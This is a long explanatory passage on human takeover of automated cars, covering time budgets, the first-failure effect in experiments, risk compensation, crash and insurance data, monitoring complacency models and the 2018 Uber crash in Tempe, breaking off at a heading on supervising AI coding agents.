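A very long time budget could make some takeovers worse, because drivers who see no danger may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it, or go back to what they were doing. The 2026 review therefore offers the hypothesis of an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows and then decline. It describes the decline as moderate and due mostly to inefficiency and a worse experience, while safety stays high. Preferences also vary. In one study cited in the review, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Based on this evidence, a budget that is too short is more dangerous than one that is too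 long. A car could also give an early notice that requires no action, followed by an urgent request.

Often the car cannot give a long warning. At 130 km/h, it must detect a problem 360 meters ahead to give the driver 10 seconds. It can do this for the known end of a motorway section, but not for a car that suddenly cuts in. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and radio warnings between cars, so that the automation can detect problems earlier and give drivers more time.

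## Why the first failure differs from later test trials

Drivers who have just taken over from an automated car are better prepared to do it again. In the first-failure effect, people respond more slowly or less well to their first automation failure than to later ones. This is a problem for safety arguments because researchers often test the same driver several times in an afternoon, while an owner may face only one emergency in the life of the car.

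In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues could compare, the average takeover time was 1.00 second shorter the second time than the first, a large difference given the overall average of 2.72 seconds. Some of the gain may come from recognizing the scene, because some experiments repeated the same scenario. Expecting a request also helps, since anticipation shortened takeover time by 0.54 seconds.

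### Causes of the effect

Someone who has never seen the automation fail has little reason to expect a failure. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) attributes the poor first response mainly to complete surprise. The person may be looking elsewhere, or may see something odd and assume the automation is handling it. After one failure, they know what to watch for.

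A driver taking over for the first time also has no rehearsed response, and has to find somewhere to put the phone and work out how firmly to turn the wheel. The BMW test driver who floored the accelerator and got no response would probably not repeat that mistake in a later trial.

Finally, a failure changes what people believe about the automation's limits, sometimes quickly. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, analyzed data from 50 people who each met four failures in a simulator session of about 90 minutes. The share who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74 percent before the session to 28 percent after it.

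What drivers learn from a first failure may fade with time. In *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?* (Mishler, 2019), 122 undergraduates each took seven drives in a simulated automated car. Their trust rose over the first three drives. On the fourth, the car met a hazard and, depending on the participant's group, avoided it, issued a takeover request, or did not react. Trust fell in the takeover-request and no-reaction groups, then partly recovered over the remaining drives. If caution fades in the same way, a driver who last experienced a failure two years ago may respond much like a beginner. This is only a guess, because trust ratings don't measure response time.

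Routine takeovers may not help much either. A Level 3 user who gets a takeover request at the end of every motorway trip practices putting down the phone and taking the wheel, but learns nothing about silent failures and may come to assume that requests are never urgent.

### Experiments with a single failure

Some researchers outside driving have built experiments around the first failure. Wickens describes one in which participants steered a simulated robotic arm past obstacles, using three camera views. They did this by hand, with a line on the screen showing the best path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. Participants practiced for several hours and then completed six trials in which the automation worked perfectly. On the seventh trial, the system received the wrong coordinates, and the line led into a table. The warning for nearby hazards failed too. The autopilot had produced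 the best results while it worked, but produced the worst when it failed.

The other experiment tested 48 people with air traffic control experience. A computer aid advised them on how to keep aircraft apart, and after several blocks of perfect advice it directed one aircraft into the path of another. Participants resolved fewer conflicts on this first failure than when the aid was right. Half of them had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes, which removed much of the loss. The size of the first-failure effect therefore depends partly on what information the operator can see.

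Both experiments compare performance at the first failure with performance under working automation, not with performance at a second failure. Some of the drop must come from losing the automation's help, which would also affect someone who expected the failure. But the researchers did measure the first failure, which is the event that a safety argument is about.

### Averaging over trials

Takeover experiments in cars usually aim instead to compare conditions. Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 92 used a within-subject design, in which each participant experiences several conditions. This design suits comparison because each person serves as their own control and the researchers need fewer participants.

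The experiment by Correa-Jullian and colleagues shows how such a design treats the first failure. In training, participants took manual control, watched the automation drive, and responded to a takeover request. They then completed four trials of about 5 minutes each, and in every trial the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. A warning appeared in two of the trials, and traffic was heavy in two. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favor any one condition.

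This makes the comparison between conditions fair, but the average for each condition then comes mostly from people who have experienced a failure in an earlier trial. Even participants in their first trial have already practiced a takeover. If practice makes everyone a second faster, the measured difference between a warning and no warning may still be right, while both averages are a second too short. Designers comparing two warnings can accept this error, but a safety argument requires an estimate of how many drivers will respond in time.

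The average of 2.72 seconds has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model has no variable for how many takeovers a driver had already experienced, so it cannot separate first responses from later ones. They cite an earlier model, based on six simulator experiments, that did include repetition. Repetition was one of three significant predictors out of seven, along with time budget and traffic density.

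One second on the mean has a much larger effect on the slowest drivers. Suppose that the earlier lognormal example, with its mean of 2.7 seconds, describes practiced drivers, and that first responses average 3.7 seconds with the same relative spread. Then σ stays at 0.519, and the center of the curve for the logarithm moves to

μ = ln 3.7 − 0.269/2 = 1.174.

A 7-second budget now lies only

(ln 7 − 1.174) / 0.519 = 1.49

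standard deviations above the center, instead of 2.10.

| Time budget | Practiced drivers who take longer | First-time drivers who take longer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 7.4% | 20% |
| 7 s | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| 10 s | 0.27% | 1.5% |

The share who miss the 7-second budget nearly quadruples. If each driver in a test takes over four times, and only the first response is slow, the pooled result is

(6.8 + 3 × 1.8) / 4 = 3.05 percent.

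The test would show that about 3 percent of takeovers come too late, although the rate for first takeovers is more than twice as high.

A mean of 3.7 seconds may be too high, because the published average of about 2.7 seconds already includes some first responses. If half the responses in that average were first responses, and these were one second slower on average than later ones, first responses would average 3.2 seconds. About 3.8 percent of drivers would then miss the 7-second budget and 0.7 percent would miss the 10-second budget. Both percentages are still more than twice the original figures.

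*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) criticizes the related habit of designing control transitions around the mean or median driver. Averaging over trials adds to that problem because it mixes each driver's first response with later, practiced ones, and owners will not have had that practice before their first failure.

How much weight the first response deserves depends on how often emergencies happen. Suppose they strike owners at random, with an average of *m* per owner over the life of the car. The share of owners who meet at least one is 1 − e^(−*m*), so the share of all emergencies that are somebody's first is

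(1 − e^(−*m*)) / *m*.

If *m* is 10, only 10 percent of emergencies are firsts, so an average over many trials is a reasonable guide. If *m* is 0.1, 95 percent are firsts. Making the automation more reliable lowers *m* and therefore brings the failure probability *p* closer to its first-time value.

### Differences between tests and everyday use

Researchers could solve the averaging problem by reporting only first trials, but the results would still come from people in an experiment, most of them in a simulator.

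The simulator may be the smaller concern. Zhang and colleagues found mean takeover times of 2.67 seconds in simple simulators, 2.84 seconds in better ones, and 2.57 seconds in the group with moving platforms or real cars. Fidelity had no significant effect in their model. However, only 5 of the 45 studies in the last group used a real car, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of realistic equipment and hardly measures the effect of danger.

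*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) makes a more direct comparison, between drivers in a simulator and drivers using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S on the road. Both groups only monitored the automation. The distributions of their times to switch to manual driving correlated strongly. This supports using simulators to compare designs, but it doesn't show that the times are equal, since the correlation would be perfect even if everyone took exactly a second longer on the road. The comparison also doesn't show what happens when a driver is reading and a crash is seconds away.

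Briefing participants before the test is harder to justify. *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies for Investigating User Experience* (Hock, Kraus and colleagues, 2018) recommends explaining all the system's limits, the action each one requires, and what happens if the participant does not take over. This reduces differences between participants caused by wild guesses about the technology, but it also teaches them, minutes before they need it, what they would otherwise learn from a first failure. By contrast, a car owner may have skimmed the manual a year ago, or bought the car used and never seen it.

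Samples are often narrow too. Correa-Jullian and colleagues' participants were 19 to 39 years old, and about 39 percent mainly used public transportation. Hock and colleagues note that researchers often recruit students at their own laboratories, and that people who volunteer because they want to try automated driving may be unwilling to switch it off. Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, so the bigger gap is that almost nobody in these samples uses the system every day. Hock and colleagues warn that behavior in a simulator is mostly an initial reaction and differs from how people behave with a system they know well.

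Even a second session can change behavior. Andersson, Habibovic and Rizgary (2021), in *First encounter effects in testing of highly automated vehicles*, had eight people travel about 40 kilometers in a highly automated car on a Swedish test track, and invited them back a week later to do it again. They were exhilarated the first time, but the second time they relaxed sooner, spent more time looking away from the road, and could concentrate better on activities such as reading. The study cannot show how much slower they would have been to take over, because it had only eight participants and used a Level 4 system that did not need them as a fallback. Still, these changes are a concern for a safety argument, and they appeared after only one previous session of about 90 minutes.

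Longer use could change behavior further. Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2020), in *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, observe that most research on how users perceive highly automated driving covers only a first contact or a single use. They set out a timeline of adaptation: a first encounter of 1 to 6 hours, learning over 3 to 4 weeks, trust development over 1 to 6 months, and adjustment for up to a year. On this timeline, a 90-minute experiment ends during the first encounter. Zhang and colleagues could not include the length of automated driving in their analysis because many studies did not report it.

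### Reasons why tests may be too pessimistic

Some features of experiments make drivers perform worse than they would in everyday use. People may respond slowly in a simulator because nothing can hurt them. According to Hock and colleagues, 80 to 90 percent of participants also report symptoms of simulator sickness, and nausea can impair driving. Between 5 and 30 percent feel too ill to finish, and losing them may change the sample in unknown ways.

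Researchers also tend to choose difficult situations. *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues, 2023) studied takeovers without time pressure in real traffic because earlier research had concentrated on urgent ones. A failure rate from a simulated crash scene would greatly exaggerate the risk at the end of a motorway section, but it is still the relevant figure for crash scenes. A safety argument therefore needs a separate value of *p* for each type of demand.

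Many experiments require participants to play a game or read until a takeover request arrives. Owners can choose to look up when traffic gets heavy, and drivers with the same freedom in Pipkorn's public-road study were often already watching the road when the request came. Owners also know their own car, while a participant may be using its controls for the first time. Months of practice could help an owner respond faster to an ordinary request, even if they also make a silent failure harder to notice.

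Nobody has shown that these biases cancel out those that make tests too optimistic. The balance probably differs between roles. At Level 2, a supervisor who doesn't notice the failure gains little from knowing the controls, so overly optimistic tests seem the greater danger.

### A test that would support the claim

To estimate how owners respond to a first failure, researchers would have to study owners who have not yet had one. They could recruit a broad sample of customers, give them no training beyond what every buyer receives, and let them use the car normally for six months or a year. Each person would then experience one surprise failure. The researchers would count anyone who did not respond as having failed, instead of leaving that person out of the average.

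Some studies have already used parts of this design. Mishler gave each participant a single critical event after three uneventful drives, Molloy and Parasuraman studied a single failure in a laboratory monitoring task, and Victor and colleagues placed one conflict at the end of a test-track drive. None of them included months of ordinary use.

Surprising drivers safely is difficult. For Level 3, the car could issue a takeover request on a clear road during a normal commute and keep driving itself if nobody responded. Owners would have to agree in advance to receive such a request at an unknown time in the coming year, which might make them slightly more alert. The test would measure how quickly they respond, but not how well they avoid a crash. A silent failure is riskier to stage, so researchers would probably need a test track, a soft obstacle and a cover story, such as a comfort survey.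 Visiting the track would make some owners suspicious.

Different types of failure may also need to be tested on different groups of drivers, because a driver who has just experienced one type is no longer a naive subject for another. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish automation that gives wrong advice from automation that gives no advice, and study the first failure of each type.

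Testing first responses takes many drivers, because each driver can contribute only one and a perfect result from 299 drivers is needed to support a success rate of 99 percent. In the lognormal example with a 10-second budget, the chance that all 299 respond in time would be about 45 percent for practiced drivers but about 1 percent for drivers facing their first failure. A manufacturer that tested only practiced drivers could easily approve a time budget that fails the 99 percent standard for its customers.

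Researchers could improve the existing evidence with much less work. They could publish individual takeover times, as Zhang and colleagues have asked, marking each participant's first response and stating what practice that person had received. This would show how slow the slowest first responses are, though not the effect of months of use.

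## Risk compensation and changes in driving over weeks of use

Months of using automation may change how much risk a driver takes, as well as the driver's takeover time. Researchers have argued about such changes in risk-taking since the 1970s, when the debate was about seat belts and better brakes.

### Peltzman, Wilde and the OECD

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman treated driving as a trade-off between safety and other things people want, such as arriving sooner. On this view, drivers wearing seat belts speed up because a crash would harm them less. The theory predicts that this offsetting behavior will cancel some of the belt's benefit, but it doesn't predict how much. Peltzman estimated from US data that the offset was virtually complete and that regulation had not reduced highway deaths. Pedestrians could be worse off, because they would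 face faster cars and get no protection from the belts.

In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger hypothesis, risk homeostasis, in which people have a target level of risk that depends on what they expect to gain or lose by driving dangerously or carefully. They take more risk when driving feels safer than the target, and more care when it feels more dangerous, until the risk they perceive matches the target. Better brakes would therefore have no lasting effect on crashes, but a large insurance discount for crash-free driving could, because it would lower the target.

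A 1990 OECD report on road safety used the concept of behavioral adaptation, which is broader than risk compensation because it covers unintended changes whatever their cause. It is also harder to refute, since it doesn't predict the size or direction of the effect, but it suits automation better. A driver who stops watching the road may be bored or believe that the car is monitoring it, rather than accepting more risk in exchange for something else.

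A simple formula separates the device from the behavior. Let *s* be the share of crashes that a device would prevent if nobody changed how they drove, and let changed behavior raise the remaining crash rate by a fraction *b*. Then

new crash rate ÷ old crash rate = (1 − *s*) × (1 + *b*).

For a device with *s* = 0.2, unchanged behavior gives 0.8. If drivers become 12.5 percent riskier, the result is 0.9, which cancels half the benefit. At 25 percent the result is 1, the full compensation that Wilde's hypothesis predicts. Above that, the device causes more crashes than it prevents.

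### Evidence on full compensation

The best-known test involved a fleet of taxis in Munich. Some had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard, and the rest had ordinary brakes but were otherwise identical. Over three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as the others, or slightly more. Wilde concluded that their drivers took more risks because they expected the brakes to protect them.

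Using a taxi fleet avoids a common problem, since private buyers who pay extra for better brakes may differ from other drivers. But equal crash rates don't prove full compensation, because they would also result if anti-lock brakes prevented few of the crashes that city taxis have and the drivers changed nothing. In the formula, *s* = 0 with *b* = 0 gives the same answer as *s* = 0.2 with *b* = 0.25, so researchers need to observe the driving as well as count the crashes. Studies in Canada, Denmark and Germany found that people with anti-lock brakes tended to drive faster, follow more closely and brake later. Some compensation therefore seems likely, at least among taxi drivers, who can fit in more fares by driving fast.

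The evidence weighs against a general rule that drivers fully offset safety measures by taking more risks. A reanalysis of Peltzman's data found numerous errors, and his model failed to predict fatality rates from before regulation. US road deaths per person fell by more than half between the 1960s, when regulation began, and 2012, mostly because of vehicle safety standards.

A seat belt law in Newfoundland allowed a more direct test. Belt use rose from 16 to 77 percent there but barely changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law at the time. Researchers recorded speeds, following distances, left turns in front of oncoming traffic and behavior at amber lights in both provinces. Driving changed in much the same way in both, except that drivers in Newfoundland slowed down on expressways, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts.

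Wilde could point to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Traffic deaths fell markedly, then returned to their earlier trend after about 18 months as people got used to the new rule. Insurance claims fell by 40 percent but returned to normal within six weeks. This is good evidence that extra care wears off, but weaker evidence that drivers restore a fixed level of risk, because that would not easily explain why claims rebounded so much sooner than deaths.

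Later research has found risk compensation in many settings, but it usually cancels less than half of the direct benefit. Recent insurance data also suggest that crash avoidance features have a net benefit. ConsumerAffairs' *Crash-avoidance technology can raise repair bills* reports a comparison by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) of similar cars with and without a package of these features. Claims for damage to other people's property were nearly 40 percent less frequent with the package, but the average claim was 15 percent larger. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), HLDI's sister organization, attributes the larger claims to the features preventing many minor collisions, so that serious ones make up more of those that remain. This is a simpler explanation than riskier driving. Overall losses from these claims were still almost 30 percent lower.

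These results may not carry over to partial automation (Level 2 systems). Automatic emergency braking does not activate on most trips, so drivers have little to adapt to. Lane centering operates continuously while it is on, and drivers see how well it works during each uneventful hour.

### A month with partial automation

IIHS and MIT's AgeLab gave 10 volunteers in Massachusetts a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for a month. The researchers used video to measure how often the drivers took both hands off the wheel or turned their attention to things like a phone or the console. They later found errors in their video coding and recoded all the S90 footage. According to the correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers using Pilot Assist were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as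 at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

The second figure is dramatic partly because it is a ratio. It would be the same whether a driver went from having both hands off the wheel 0.2 percent of the time to 3.4 percent or from 2 percent to 34 percent, though the risks would be very different. Taking both hands off is also less serious than looking away, since a driver who is watching the road can grab the wheel quickly.

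The team then applied the same analysis to three groups of nine or ten drivers, comparing the first two weeks with the next two (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*). In two groups, distraction and hands-free driving with Pilot Assist increased in the second period. The third group did both a lot from the start. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that those drivers may have spent much of their time in conditions where the system works well.

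The group that was distracted from the start shows that drivers can adapt before a trial has recorded any careful driving. A manufacturer's safety argument therefore can't rely on even the first few days of results by assuming that every driver starts out careful and changes slowly. Drivers also adapt to the safeguards. *Finding windows of opportunity* (2025) studied 14 new users of Tesla's Autopilot and found that they learned when they could do other things between attention reminders.

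### Choosing when to use automation

Comparing automated with manual driving is difficult because drivers choose when to switch the automation on. If they choose quiet stretches of road, where they would be more likely to text even when driving manually, automation will seem to cause texting even if it has no effect.

Researchers in Utah gave 30 commuters a Level 2 car for six to eight weeks and told them not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week. None had used such a system before. The researchers picked a day with similar weather for comparison, and covered the automation display with tape when they coded the drivers' behavior from video, so they would not know whether the automation was on.

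Drivers showed more signs of fatigue and texted more with automation than during stretches when they chose to drive by hand, but not significantly more than on days when they had to drive by hand. They listened to the radio more, which poses little safety concern. They also used automation less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder, and the researchers conclude that drivers mostly adapted sensibly by taking control in those conditions.

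This is strong evidence against blaming automation for everything drivers do while it is on. It also weakens any comparison between Pilot Assist and manual driving that lets drivers choose when to use the system. That choice does not as easily explain the rise in disengagement from the first weeks to the later ones, unless the volunteers also changed where they used the system.

The Utah results are less reassuring about supervision. Commuters who received system warnings, mostly for not keeping enough force on the wheel, received them more often over the weeks, and some treated them as a nuisance. AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* also links experience with more warnings, and its survey found that drivers became more comfortable not monitoring the automation closely. Such changes can lead drivers to check reliable automation less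 often.

Drivers who take manual control in difficult conditions also avoid only the problems they can foresee. A commuter who switches off the automation in a snowstorm avoids many demands to take over. The remaining demands come unexpectedly on easy roads, such as where lane markings are worn on a clear afternoon, and those are the conditions in which people feel freest to look at a phone. The rate of demands, *d*, may fall while the probability of failing to respond to one safely, *p*, rises.

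### Carry-over into manual driving

Habits that drivers form with automation may persist after they switch it off. For example, adaptive cruise control holds a set following distance, and drivers may come to see that distance as normal.

Suppose a driver at 100 km/h used to leave 1.8 seconds, or 50 meters. After months with the cruise control set to 1.2 seconds, they leave 33 meters when driving by hand. The car ahead then brakes hard, and the driver brakes just as hard but 1.5 seconds later. During the delay, the driver's car covers

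27.8 m/s × 1.5 s = 42 meters,

and the gap shrinks by that amount before both cars stop. The old gap would have been enough, but the new one leads to a collision. The cruise control could use the shorter gap safely if it reacted within 1.2 seconds, which this driver cannot do.

Carry-over can also help. Research on adaptive cruise control links its use to longer following distances and less tailgating, so a habitual tailgater might learn to leave more room. The effect depends on the gap the driver selects and the gap they kept before using the system.

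Evidence on carry-over to driving without the system is more limited than evidence on behavior while it is on. Pipkorn's test-track experiment found slight changes in speed and acceleration, but drivers had used automation for at most 14 minutes, so the results provide little evidence about habits that last for days.

Carry-over could also hide effects in studies like the one in Utah. The commuters drove manually on some days and used automation the rest of the week. If using automation had led them to use their phones more in general, phone use would have risen on both kinds of day, and comparing the days would have shown no difference. Phone use did rise from week to week, whether or not the automation was on. The researchers think the commuters may simply have grown comfortable doing other things in these cars, and texting was unusually rare in the first week, perhaps because the cameras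 were new. To separate the explanations, researchers would need a second group that drove the same cars for eight weeks and never used the automation.

### Crash and insurance data

Crash rates combine the direct effect of automation with all these changes in behavior. They also include manual driving, so they would capture any changes that carry over to it. The most detailed evidence comes from Nissan and BMW cars of the 2010s.

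HLDI first looked at insurance claims and found that Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning had 8 percent fewer property damage claims than those without. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction. BMWs with the same safety features had 13 percent fewer claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 percent fewer. Adding lane centering again brought no significant further reduction. The apparent benefit of BMW's cruise control is doubtful, because cars with it also had a better emergency braking system, which used a camera as well as radar and worked over a wider range of speeds.

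Claims data don't show what kind of road a crash happened on, so claims for parking-lot dents could hide any benefit on highways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, used police reports from 17 states and counted only rear-end collisions and unintentional lane departures, the crashes that partial automation might prevent. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the state and the model year. She then repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely use the system. If the automation prevents crashes, the reduction should be much smaller on those roads.

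| Rogues with partial automation, compared with Rogues that have only the relevant safety features | Crash rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes, highways | 0.74 | 0.55–1.00 |
| Rear-end crashes, low-speed roads | 0.57 | 0.41–0.80 |
| Lane departures, highways | 0.75 | 0.56–1.00 |
| Lane departures, low-speed roads | 0.69 | 0.51–0.93 |
| Lane departures, highways in the dark | 0.57 | 0.35–0.94 |

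Cars with partial automation had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on highways, but the reductions were at least as large on roads where the system was mostly off, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference. Headlights may be one factor, because IIHS (2024) learned from Nissan's marketing material that Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good ones. Better headlights would fit the large reduction in the dark but explain less of the reduction in rear-end crashes, since the car ahead has taillights. People who paid for the optional system may also have been more careful drivers or used different roads. BMWs with partial automation had 11 percent fewer lane departures on highways than those with lane departure prevention alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

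Studies of other manufacturers' systems suggest little effect either way. Cicchino cites research on General Motors' Super Cruise that found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between cars with and without it. Another analysis adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the amount of freeway driving and found that the rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. A field study of Cadillac drivers found less hard braking with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions, so any risk compensation was not large enough to produce more hard braking.

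Newer data have not settled the question. The cars in Cicchino's study had early systems, and current ones may work better. HLDI has since studied crash avoidance features on 2015–23 Mazdas, but even the most comprehensive package had no lane centering, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features*. In 2024, IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats. By July 2026 he was more positive. WTOP's *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) reports him saying that these systems can have a safety benefit, though he still worried that they enable distraction. The article gives no crash figures to support his change in tone.

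Low use makes all these results hard to interpret. In one field test that Cicchino cites, drivers used Pilot Assist for only 8 to 20 percent of their highway miles on average, depending on the version. Suppose that BMW owners used their system for a share *u* = 0.2 of highway miles, and that it multiplied the rate of lane departure crashes by *k* while it was on. If nothing else differed between the cars, the overall ratio would be

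*R* = (1 − *u*) + *u* × *k*, so *k* = 1 + (*R* − 1) / *u*.

The confidence interval for the BMWs runs from 0.68 to 1.17. At the upper end, *k* is 1.85, so the data are consistent with the system raising the rate of lane departure crashes by 85 percent while it is on. They are also consistent with the system preventing every such crash while it is on, which would give *R* = 0.8, well inside the interval. To narrow this range, researchers need to record when the automation is on, as Cicchino recommends. Until they do, a manufacturer cannot use an unchanged crash rate as evidence that its customers are supervising the car.

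## Reduced checking of reliable automation

When a car has steered correctly at every check for months, its driver can start to think checking is pointless. People who monitor autopilots, chemical plants and AI programs that write software face the same temptation to stop checking.

Researchers distinguish several ways monitoring fails. Suppose an operator watches a controller that keeps a chemical tank at the right temperature, and plant procedure requires her to read a separate thermometer every hour. If she reads it only once a shift because the controller has always been right, she is complacent. If she reads it every hour but becomes less likely to notice a wrong value as the night goes on, she shows a vigilance decrement, a decline in detection with time on watch. If she follows a controller prompt to add heat even though the thermometer already reads too high, she shows automation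 bias, the tendency to give the automation's output too much weight relative to other evidence. This bias also includes failing to act because no alarm has sounded.

The remedies differ too. A break after half an hour should help with a vigilance decrement, but it will do little to change a habit the operator has formed over a year.

### Experiments on missed failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In two experiments, 40 people used a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand, while automation looked for system malfunctions and missed some of them. The share of malfunctions it caught stayed constant for some participants, either low or high, and switched between low and high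 every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation had varying reliability.

This result supports the claim that people check automation less when its performance never changes and they are busy with other tasks. It does not show that people check good automation less than bad automation, as it is often taken to, because the experiment compared constant with changing reliability, and the constant level could be low. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. A driver using Level 2 automation may well have another task too, such as using a phone.

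The automation in that study failed repeatedly, but in Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), it failed once in a 30-minute session. One group did three flight tasks at once, another did only the monitoring task, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. People doing all three flight tasks were worse at noticing the automation's failure than at noticing engine malfunctions under manual control. Both they and the people doing the vigilance task were more likely to notice the failure if it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10. People who did only the monitoring task did equally well in both periods.

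The decline over half an hour is a vigilance decrement, while the gap between automated and manual control is closer to complacency. A driver two hours into a motorway trip could suffer from both.

Automating more of a task seems to make failures harder to handle. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis of the degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the automation does, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out an action. With more automation, people performed better while it worked, but were less aware of the situation and coped worse when it failed. These losses were most likely when the automation chose the action as well as analyzing information. By this account, a display that highlights an overheating tank leaves the operator better prepared for a failure than one that also picks the valve. Poor performance after a failure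 doesn't prove that people had checked less, because they may also have lost practice at the task.

### How often an operator should check

Missed failures alone don't show that an operator was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers had inferred complacency from misses without establishing how often a good operator would have checked the automation. An operator with several tasks cannot watch everything at once, so even one who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. On this view, complacency means checking less often than an optimal observer would, so researchers have to work out the optimal rate before they can judge whether an operator was complacent.

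A simple model gives one. Suppose that each check costs *c*, that failures occur at random at an average rate λ, and that a failure costs *L* per unit of time until the operator finds it. The operator checks at regular intervals of length *T*, so checking costs *c*/*T* per unit of time. A failure is equally likely to start at any point between two checks. It therefore lasts *T*/2 on average and costs *LT*/2. Since failures occur at rate λ, the average total cost per unit of time is

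*C* = *c*/*T* + λ*LT*/2.

Frequent checks make the first term large, and infrequent checks make the second term large. The total is lowest where its slope, −*c*/*T*² + λ*L*/2, equals zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/(λ*L*)).

Suppose that in the chemical plant, reading the thermometer takes $2 worth of the operator's time, a failed controller spoils $400 worth of product an hour, and the controller fails once in 100 hours. The best interval between readings is √(4/(0.01 × 400)) = 1 hour. The plant then buys a controller that fails once in 10,000 hours.

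| | Old controller, hourly checks | New controller, hourly checks | New controller, best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between checks | 1 hour | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Checking cost per hour | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| Spoiled product per hour | $2.00 | $0.02 | $0.20 |
| Total per hour | $4.00 | $2.02 | $0.40 |

Failures are now 100 times rarer, but the best interval between checks is ten times longer, so each failure lasts ten times longer and expected harm falls only tenfold. An engineer who claims a hundredfold reduction is assuming that hourly checks will continue, which would make the combined loss from checking and failures five times higher than necessary. An operator who checks every 10 hours isn't complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard, even though she will take 5 hours on average to find a failure.

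The model assumes that failures occur at a constant rate and that two almost never occur between consecutive checks. It also assumes that a check always reveals an ongoing failure and that the operator then ends it immediately. If each check has only a 50% chance of revealing the failure, the average failure lasts 1.5*T* instead of 0.5*T*.

Operators will choose the best checking interval only if they also know the failure rate and care about the full loss. Someone who has never seen a failure may greatly underestimate the rate and check far too rarely. If three quarters of the loss falls on other people and the operator ignores that part, she will prefer an interval twice as long as the one that is best for everyone.

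For driving, the least realistic assumption is that harm builds up steadily. A car drifting toward the edge of its lane may do no damage for 3 seconds and then crash. Let *B* be the time budget and *K* the cost of a crash, and assume that a driver who looks within the time budget always prevents it. If the driver looks at intervals *T* longer than *B*, a failure leads to a crash with probability 1 − *B*/*T*. The average cost is then

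*c*/*T* + λ*K*(1 − *B*/*T*) = λ*K* + (*c* − λ*KB*)/*T*.

In this version, the driver's best policy is either to look every *B* seconds, which catches every failure, or never to look. The driver should look only if the penalty for each look is less than λ*KB*.

Suppose a crash costs $10 million and the time budget is 3 seconds. With one failure per 10,000 hours, a look is worth up to 83 cents. With one per million hours, a look is worth less than a cent, and an hour of constant watching is worth $10. A driver who values an hour of reading at more than that would stop watching. Making the automation 100 times more reliable would then raise the crash rate from zero to one per million hours.

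Real drivers don't calculate like this, and many keep looking at the road out of habit, interest or fear. But the two versions of the model lead to different conclusions about whether more reliable automation reduces harm at all, so anyone whose safety argument relies on a supervisor has to establish how quickly a failure causes damage.

### A professional supervisor in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was paying an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the automation detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object and never predicted her path correctly. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, so the failure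 was in effect silent for the operator.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It identified her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

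The investigators also blamed Uber's safety management. A few months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one. It could review video of its operators at work but rarely did. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the automation was driving.

One crash cannot show how often trained operators look away, and some people watch videos while driving ordinary cars. Still, this operator had training, a salary for supervising and a company rule against using a phone, and a typical owner of a Level 2 car has none of these. Moray and Inagaki's objection does not apply here, because the job required continuous watching. Uber had no regular way to find out whether its operators were doing this.

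### People supervising AI coding agents

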